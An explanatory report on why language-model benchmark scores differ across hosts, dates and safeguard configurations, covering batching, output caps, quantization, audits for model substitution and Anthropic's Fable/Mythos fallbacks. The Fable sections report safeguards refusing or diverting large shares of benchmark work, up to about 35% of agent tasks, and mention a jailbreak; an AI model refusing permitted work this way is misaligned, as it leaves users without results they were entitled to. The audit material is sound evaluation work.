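Google Cloud describes replies at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic". Batching causes much of the remaining variation by changing how numbers are rounded, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

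In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab says that nearly all endpoints give varying results primarily because batch size changes, which affects how the software divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no customer can see or control. Many people assumed that replies vary because a chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is not the main cause, since the usual calculations in a language model do not depend on which one finishes first.

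Future AGI reports that the lab tested this explanation by sending one prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. When the lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Different wording does not always mean a different answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured both. They ran five hosted models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now old, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the results for GPT-4o with solved examples:

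| Task | Questions with identical text in all ten runs | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| College maths | 0% | 50.0% |

On logical deduction, the variation hardly affects the score. On college maths, GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly in every run and 88% in at least one run, with a median score of 69%. Across the 80 combinations of model, task and prompt, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by up to 15 points, though many combinations varied much less.

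Longer replies tended to vary more, in both text and final answers. This is a reason to expect reasoning models to vary too, since they write much more before they answer, although Atil and colleagues did not test any.

The researchers also ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, and its replies were the same every time. This supports the view that the variation comes from the hosting software rather than the neural network. Anyone who runs published weights can give up speed for repeatability in the same way, but customers of a closed model can only repeat the test and measure how much the results vary.

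## The same weights served by different companies: 103 endpoints compared

When several companies host the same published weights, a difference between their endpoints' scores should come from the hosting.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 endpoints for six open-weight models with reference deployments, in which Artificial Analysis runs the published weights itself. An index value of 100 means that an endpoint matched the reference. In tests between 8 October and 4 November 2026, 24 endpoints scored statistically below the reference.

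| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of index values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

### How the index and its intervals work

Under Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, each reference runs the official weights at the developer's recommended precision on vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. The reference and every endpoint take the same three tests. BFCL-500 has 500 tool-calling tasks and is run three times. HLE-250 has 250 of the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written academic test, and is run ten times. AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about sets of documents that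 total around 100,000 tokens and is run 25 times.

Each request uses the highest reasoning mode and output limit that the endpoint supports, so if a token limit cuts off a reply, that limit is the host's, not the evaluator's.

For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's score by the reference's score, and the index is the average of the three ratios, expressed as percentages. An endpoint that matches the reference on two tests and scores half as high on the third has an index of (100 + 100 + 50) / 3, or about 83.

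The 95% intervals come from the variation between runs. Student's t-distribution makes them wider when there are few runs. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval is ±2.5 points after three runs and ±0.7 after ten. To get the interval for the average of the three tests, Artificial Analysis adds the squares of their intervals, takes the square root and divides by three. Intervals of ±5%, ±2.5% and ±4% of the reference's score would give √(5² + 2.5² + 4²) / 3, or ±2.3%. If the reference is equally uncertain, the interval for the comparison grows to ±3.2%. An endpoint at 96% of the reference's score would then count as below the reference, and one at 97% as in line with it.

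The actual intervals average about ±4.3, so an endpoint that counts as "in line" could still be losing a few per cent of the model's accuracy. False alarms are a smaller concern, because if all 103 endpoints had been equivalent to their references, only two or three would have landed below by chance, far fewer than the 24 that did. Because the intervals come from repeated runs, they do not account for the choice of questions, and AA-LCR-25 has only 25 questions.

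The reference is also a served system, so its hosting software can have faults. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to SGLang's code for reading tool calls. The reference is not an upper limit either, since some endpoints score 104.

### Output caps

The largest losses came from hosts that limit reply length. The results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, show how large these losses can be. Ten runs of HLE-250 produce 2,500 replies, so each percentage point equals 25 right answers. The last column gives the index an endpoint would have if it matched the reference on the other two tests.

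| GLM-5.3 deployment | HLE-250 score | Right answers out of 2,500 | Index if the other tests match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 63.6% | 1,590 | 100 |
| Endpoint with a 32,000-token cap | 24.8% | 620 | 79.7 |
| Endpoint with a 16,384-token cap | 7.6% | 190 | 70.6 |

If the cap is the only difference, about 190 of the reference's 1,590 right answers took at most 16,384 tokens, another 430 took at most 32,000, and the remaining 970 took more than 32,000. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports a limit of 128,000 tokens for one of its coding tests.

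A cap can also reverse a comparison between models. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash, a separate model in the same family, scored 55.4% on HLE-250, about 8 points below GLM-5.3's reference. Someone who tested GLM-5.3 at the endpoint with the 32,000-token cap would conclude that Flash was better by more than 30 points.

Flash had the same problem at two endpoints with caps of about 32,000 tokens. About half of their replies to HLE-250 reached the cap before giving an answer, and the endpoints scored 22.3% and 28.5%. Another GLM-5.3 endpoint scored 19.6%, and most of its replies repeated the same reasoning until they reached the output limit.

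A time limit can have the same effect as a token limit. If an endpoint produces 50 tokens a second, a ten-minute timeout cuts off any reply longer than 30,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis found endpoints with fixed timeouts, and others whose streamed replies ended before the model had finished. Both faults truncate the longest answers, which hard questions tend to require.

### Less reasoning at the same setting

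Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens per reply than the reference, although the requested settings were the same and no replies were cut off. They scored 48.4% and 48.6% on HLE-250, compared with 55.4% for the reference. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, the lowest-scoring endpoints for gpt-oss-120B and GLM-5.2 produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference.

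One possible cause is a setting that doesn't reach the host correctly. In its earlier tests of hosting companies, Epoch AI found that OpenRouter did not pass the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120B to Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

### Mishandled tool calls

A model calls a tool by writing tokens in a special format. The host's software must convert them into a structured call with the tool's name and arguments. Suppose a tool for changing a flight requires the booking ID as text, "48213". If the host's software returns the number 48213 instead, the call can fail even though the model chose the right tool and booking.

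Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, made this kind of error. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on BFCL-500, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but were within 2 points of the reference on the other two tests. Three GLM-5.3 endpoints scored between 50.7% and 51.9% on BFCL-500, compared with 57.3% for the reference. One reordered the arguments and dropped some, another corrupted their names, and the third returned structured arguments as plain text. In August, some gpt-oss-120B endpoints scored 22% on the same test, compared with 37% for the reference.

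These results would be a misleading measure of the model's skill with tools, but a customer who builds an agent on such an endpoint will see the same failures.

One endpoint scored low on both HLE-250 and AA-LCR-25 without cut-off replies or reduced reasoning. Artificial Analysis could not identify the cause.

### Epoch AI's earlier tests

Epoch AI had found many of the same faults using GPQA Diamond, with four runs for each combination of model and host. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut off replies before they reached the advertised length limits. Other hosts returned empty or incomplete replies before reaching any limit. For GLM-4.6, several hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, which substantially lowered their scores.

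Hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that bugs are common after a release and that hosts fix them over time. Benchmark organisations want to publish results for a new model as soon as possible, when such bugs are most likely to affect its score.

### Do 4-bit weights lower the score?

When an endpoint performs badly, users often suspect quantization, storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 120 billion weights from 240 gigabytes to 60, so the host needs fewer chips and can often produce tokens faster.

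Storing weights in fewer bits means rounding them. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so each small block of weights also has a shared scaling factor. If the factor is 0.125, a weight of 0.29 is divided by 0.125 to give 2.32, which is rounded to 2. Multiplying by the factor again gives 0.25, which the model uses in place of 0.29.

In the November results, endpoints with 4-bit weights mostly matched the reference. All three such endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash had index values from 97.2 to 104.2, in line with an 8-bit reference. A 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open was in line with a 16-bit reference, and Artificial Analysis reports that 4-bit serving also "holds up" for GLM-5.3. The official weights for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K3 are already partly 4-bit, so their reference endpoints also use 4-bit weights in part.

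Few of these endpoints are known to use fewer bits than the reference, and the intervals do not rule out losses of a few per cent. Such losses would still be small compared with those from output caps.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) compared five older models with their 8-bit versions. MMLU scores changed by less than half a point. Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on MATH, while Llama 3 70B rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on GPQA Diamond. The effect of quantization therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

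Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, attribute larger losses to quantization. They tested 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B. Across these endpoints, an overall quality score ranged from 73.8 to 78.6, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. (The paper's text gives the AIME gap as 12.5 points, but the figures in its results table differ by 9.5.) Six endpoints that were labelled as 8-bit or had names such as "Turbo" scored 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 that the paper classes as 16-bit. The six also averaged 92.1 out of 100 on a measure of how closely an endpoint's token probabilities match a reference, compared with 99.7 for the others.

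This comparison does not isolate quantization as the cause of the 9-point gap on AIME 2025. *Token Arena* uses a 16-bit endpoint at Cerebras as its "full-precision" reference, but OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120B's weights in 4-bit form, and storing them in 16 bits does not add information. The faster endpoints may also have differed in other ways, such as output caps or the amount of reasoning. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three of them, though the endpoints probably did behave differently.

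### Comparing samples of text

A benchmark score is weak evidence about which model an endpoint serves. The genuine GLM-5.3 can score 7.6% because of a cap, and a cheaper substitute might score as well as the stated model on an easy test. Auditors have therefore developed tests that compare an endpoint's output with text generated from the published weights.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) sends the same prompts to an endpoint and a reference, collects several replies to each prompt from both, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 9. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, the expected distance is zero. To test whether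 a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "endpoint" and "reference" many times and count how often the distance is at least 8.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five models. Its power was lower when the auditor received only text, as is usual with an API, and not the individual tokens. In that setting, the test always detected one kind of 4-bit weights for Llama 3.1 8B but detected 8-bit weights only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It always detected a switch to a different model family, and it detected switches between closely related Llama models about 75% of the time.

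The test flagged 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints audited in summer 2024. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Different decoding could also produce a large distance, so this does not show that Perplexity substituted another model.

### Ranking one reply against many

Sending a prompt ten times in a row is unusual, so a dishonest host could recognise the audit and serve the genuine model until the audit ends. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once. They generate 100 replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the model, score all the replies, including the endpoint's, by how highly the local model ranks their tokens, and find where the endpoint's score falls among the other 100.

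If the endpoint serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank. Over 100 prompts, about ten replies should rank in the most surprising tenth. If 30 do, the endpoint is probably serving something else.

Zhu and colleagues report the test's statistical power averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions. Neither this test nor the character-matching test can reliably detect 8-bit weights.

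The rank-based test is less sensitive to harmless formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's endpoint, the character-matching test flagged it every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the character-matching test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time, close to the 19% for their rank-based test.

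### Allowing for legitimate differences in serving

Honest hosts use different temperatures and repetition penalties, and may add a default system prompt. These choices all change the generated text, so a test that requires one exact distribution will flag some honest hosts.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that changing a setting shifts all the replies together, while swapping the model on some requests adds individual replies that are unusual for the stated model. The method runs the endpoint's replies through a local copy of the stated model and measures how surprising each token is by the negative logarithm of its probability.

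In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the average surprise is 1.14. Choosing D has a surprise of 3.00, which is 1.85 above average, and choosing A is 0.45 below it. The method adds up these differences over the whole reply and divides by the standard deviation expected for the sum:

z = Σ(surprise − expected surprise) / √Σ(variance of the surprise)

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the z-scores of all the replies add up to roughly zero, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings, and counts the replies whose z-score is still above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking a value that the count would exceed at most 5% of the time under any of them. For 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies.

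On 26 endpoints classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers relied on the hosts' own information and a short probe for this classification, so they could not rule out that a host was misreporting its model. They measured power on simulated mixtures in which a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Stated model | Substitute | Power, replies up to 30 tokens | Power, replies up to 400 tokens |
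|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, stated model and reply length. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In longer replies, the test almost never detected the version of that release from the developer's own platform, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests.

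Mei and colleagues also adapted the two earlier tests to allow for the same range of configurations and tried them on the shorter replies. Neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions. Tolerating legitimate differences in configuration makes it much harder to detect a host that swaps the model only occasionally.

Even with this allowance, an alarm does not prove substitution. The test flagged one Qwen endpoint, whose host openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short replies, but on longer ones the test flagged some Gemma endpoints in up to 53% of audits. Several of those also ignored the temperature setting or added a system prompt, so the lower precision may not have been the reason.

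### Why these checks are weaker for closed models

The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are not published, so an auditor cannot use the rank-based test or API-TAIL, which both need the stated model's own probabilities. An auditor can still compare two endpoints offered as the same closed model, such as the developer's API and a cloud company's.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for detecting substituted models. The test prompts an endpoint for random numbers and strings and compares the replies with samples from an endpoint the auditor trusts. This works because each model has its own biases when generating random output. For pairs of models that differed enough to qualify, the test had an average power of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% when a substitute answered 30% of requests. The paper also cites a study of unofficial resellers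 in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that appeared to be the far smaller GLM-4-9B.

When Zhang and colleagues compared hosts that offered the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantization and low-level software. An auditor can run an open model's weights under many settings to learn how much variation is normal. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, so a difference between two endpoints could come from different weights, a hidden system prompt, a safeguard or the hosting software.

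If the developer's own endpoint is the reference, the auditor cannot check the reference. The developer could serve a quantized version everywhere, and every endpoint would match. Comparing new replies with old ones can reveal a change over time, but not whether the weights changed.

Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with Llama 3 8B, using such an environment reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with a single request. The host has to adopt the technology, and the developer of a closed model would also have to publish an identifier for the weights so that customers could check the certificate against it.

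## The same weights under different safeguards: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Outsiders cannot check whether two endpoints for a closed model run the same weights, but the developer sometimes says that they do. Anthropic sells one network under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to all customers, and its safeguards route some requests, mainly on cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

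Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5, published in June, describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations with the same underlying weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe those later versions the same way. If both configurations take the same test in the same way, a gap between their scores should come from the safeguards or from chance.

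### What happens to a flagged request

Classifiers screen requests to Fable. In version 5, they looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's replies). Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously to release the model sooner, and that most requests related to biology or chemistry would fall back for the time being.

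In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answered in Fable 5's place, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the developer received a refusal with no answer unless they had set up a fallback. Two evaluators could therefore send Fable 5 the same question, and one could get an empty reply while the other got an answer from Opus 4.8.

At launch, the safeguard for frontier model development changed the model's capabilities while the model was running. Anthropic replaced it with the ordinary fallback within two days. A safeguard that weakens the model itself can lower a score without producing refusals for an evaluator to count.

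In version 5.1, Opus 4.8 takes over flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 takes over flagged biology requests. Version 5.2 works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, API customers still have to set up the fallback themselves.

### Scores for the two configurations

Anthropic has published scores for both configurations on several benchmarks. The last column gives the score of Opus 4.8 working alone, where Anthropic reported one. All scores are percentages.

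| Benchmark | Version | Mythos | Fable | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45 | 42.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | – |

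Fable and Mythos score within half a point of each other on the two SWE-bench tests, which consist of repairs to real software, and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer from screenshots. The gaps are larger on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line. Version 4.0 of that benchmark has 66 tasks and emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and GPU performance.

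In a footnote on its launch page, Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened (quoted in paddo's 2026 blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). If "earlier" means that Anthropic ran the test before it finished tuning the classifiers, customers of the released Fable 5.1 may lose less than 5 points.

Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts at these tasks and Fable 5.1 made 990, and Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The standard error of the gap is √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 10 points. These standard errors match those obtained by treating every attempt as a separate question, which overstates the noise for a fixed set of tasks, so the interval is too wide for these 66 tasks. On other tasks the gap could be much larger or smaller, depending on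 how many trigger the classifiers.

The 0.7-point gap for version 5.2 is too small to distinguish from chance. The standard errors for the previous generation on the same benchmark were 3.5 to 4.5 points.

### What the fallback cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic published both configurations' scores, the fallback model's own score and the share of trials that used the fallback. These figures are enough to estimate how much the fallback lowered Fable 5's score. The benchmark has 89 tasks, each attempted five times, for a total of 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 took over the task.

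Suppose these 93 trials were a random sample, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does on the whole benchmark. Fable's expected score would be a weighted average:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

Fable 5 scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points lower, a difference of about 12 trials. If 88.0% of the trials without an intervention succeeded, only about 70% of the diverted trials did.

Classifiers do not pick trials at random, however, and the calculation can do without that assumption. Let d be the share of trials that the classifiers divert. The remaining trials run on the same weights in both configurations, so they should add the same amount to both scores and cancel out in the difference:

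Mythos score − Fable score = d × (Mythos's success rate on the kind of trial that gets diverted − Fable's success rate on it)

The gap is 3.7 points and d is 0.209, so the difference in brackets is about 17.7 points. On the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points. Fable 5 therefore lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although only a fifth of its trials fell back.

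One possible reason is that the classifiers flag the tasks on which Mythos is furthest ahead. If Opus 4.8 trailed by 17.7 points on those tasks and by 2.0 points on the rest, its overall deficit would be the reported 5.3 points, and the switch itself would have caused no further loss. The switch may also lower the score, because Opus 4.8 has to continue another model's half-finished work with less time left.

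Chance is a third possible explanation for part or all of the 2.6-point shortfall. Anthropic gives no error bars for these scores, but if each trial counts as a separate question, the shortfall has a standard error of about 2.1 points. This estimate again overstates the noise for a fixed set of tasks.

Task-by-task results could distinguish between the first two explanations. For the tasks that triggered the classifiers, an evaluator would compare Opus 4.8's results when it started from scratch with its results when it took over from Fable.

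The formula also implies that fallbacks will barely affect a score if few requests fall back, or if the fallback model is about as good as Mythos on the flagged questions. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 is 11 points behind Mythos 5 but Fable 5 is only 0.3 points behind, which suggests that few trials fell back.

### How Anthropic scored interrupted tasks

On most benchmarks, an Opus model finished the tasks that a safeguard interrupted. But on OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of 108 computer tasks, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on interrupted tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 also scored zero on these tasks, while Fable 5.1 had a fallback. Anthropic notes that interventions probably lowered both models' scores.

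The AutomationBench score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Some of that rise may come from the change in how interrupted tasks were handled, and Anthropic does not report how many tasks this affected.

On Toolathlon, a test of work with office and web tools, 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. Those four could have added at most 1.2 points to Fable 5.1's score of 77.8%. Anthropic ran the other Claude models in this comparison with their safeguards off. Opus 4.8 scored 79.9%, so falling back to it may not have been a disadvantage here.

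In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work, so Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 in June. By September it was reporting 86.3% for Fable 5 and 87.6% for Fable 5.1. When Anthropic compared single agents with teams of agents on this benchmark, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but less than 1% of all turns. Because of the fallback, Anthropic recommends using those results only to compare the agent set-ups.

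### What independent testers found in June 2026

Independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they could not repeat the paired comparison. They also had to decide what to do when Fable 5 did not answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, calls their options "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable without help from Opus 4.8, and "practical" evaluation, which counts refusals and fallbacks as part of the product.

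Artificial Analysis included fallback answers in its Intelligence Index. About 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came first with 64.9. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in the same newsletter, lists Opus 4.8 second, about four points behind, and describes the top entry as Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8".

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included fallback answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index was nearly the same in both, at 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

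The 37.6-point difference on GPQA Diamond equals about 74 of the 198 questions. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers that put Fable in second place, which a reader could not tell from the score alone. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, less than a point above Fable's blended score.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. They ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task and recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. The testers separated the tasks that Fable completed alone from the rest:

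| System | Tasks Fable 5 completed alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | – |

The pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the composite would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The composite may exclude some of the refused tasks.

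The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, at first declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The foundation did not want to expose its private questions. By September, Anthropic was citing the foundation's results for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The share of work that the safeguards interrupt varies widely between tests:

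| Test or use | Model | Unit | Share refused or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' use at launch | Fable 5 | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | Tasks | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 | Trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | Tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Fable 5 | Questions | At least 37.6% |
| Toolathlon | Fable 5.1 | Trials | 4.6% |
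| ProgramBench, single agents and teams | Fable 5.1 | Runs | 72% |

The launch figure is an average over all customer use, so it is a poor guide to how often a science or security benchmark will trigger the classifiers.

### New safeguards under the same name

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards, prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

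Some users then complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, a rerun by the benchmark BridgeBench showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. That explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had just added a classifier, but paddo's account is second-hand. Without BridgeBench's own scores and a count of the diverted tasks, we cannot tell how far the results fell or whether the fallback explains the whole drop. An outside test also could not have confirmed that the weights were the same.

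Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms. After such an update, the same weights could score well above 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, even with every refusal counted as a failure. A score for Fable 5 therefore needs a test date as well as a model name.

### Should a composite have one place in a ranking?

One argument for a single entry is that ordinary customers cannot buy Fable without its safeguards. A blended score measures what they receive when the fallback is on, and most of them cannot use Mythos. paddo calls testing the composite "the honest choice", although the result is "the score of the model you are allowed".

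One objection to the blended score is that it appears under the name "Fable 5" even though some of the answers come from another model, which also holds second place on Artificial Analysis' index under its own name. The score also doesn't describe the experience of developers who leave the API at its default settings. They get refusals, so for graduate-level science questions in June, 55.56% was the more realistic figure for them. The blended score's rank also depends on how many of a benchmark's questions touch on biology, chemistry or security, and on which fallback model the evaluator selects.

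The disagreement is largely about what a ranking is for. Someone choosing a product needs the blended score if they plan to use the fallback, and the score that counts refusals as failures if they don't. Vals AI publishes both, which serves both kinds of customer. If an entry also names the fallback model and gives the fallback rate, readers can see how much of the work Fable did.

Neither score is enough for a researcher who wants to know what the weights can do. It is better to count only the tasks that Fable completed alone, provided that every other model is scored on the same tasks, as on Agents' Last Exam. But this leaves out most of the biology and cybersecurity tasks. Measuring the weights on those tasks requires Mythos, which only Anthropic and the organisations it has approved can run.

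## The same model name on different dates: GPT-4 in 2023 and later monitoring

Fable's safeguards changed between June and September while its name stayed the same. Companies also change the weights behind a name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.1 and with the default system prompt.

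The result that drew most attention came from a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right on 97.6% of the numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

### What composite numbers reveal

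Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "yes" would score 100% on this test and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, although neither checks whether a number is prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 shifted from "composite" toward "prime". In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task.

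In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revised study that added 500 composite numbers of their own. The last three rows of this table show what some simple rules would score on the same kind of test, in per cent:

| Version or rule | Primes right | Composites right | All numbers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 |
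| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| Always "prime" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Last digit only | 100 | 67.4 | 83.7 |

When the test includes composite numbers, GPT-4's score falls by 33 points instead of 95. The June version does about as well as a program that always answers "composite", but the March version does much better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

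The rule in the last row suggests an explanation. It calls a number composite if the last digit is even or a 5, and prime otherwise. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in one of those digits. The rule would score 83.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not distinguish composites from primes in their test.

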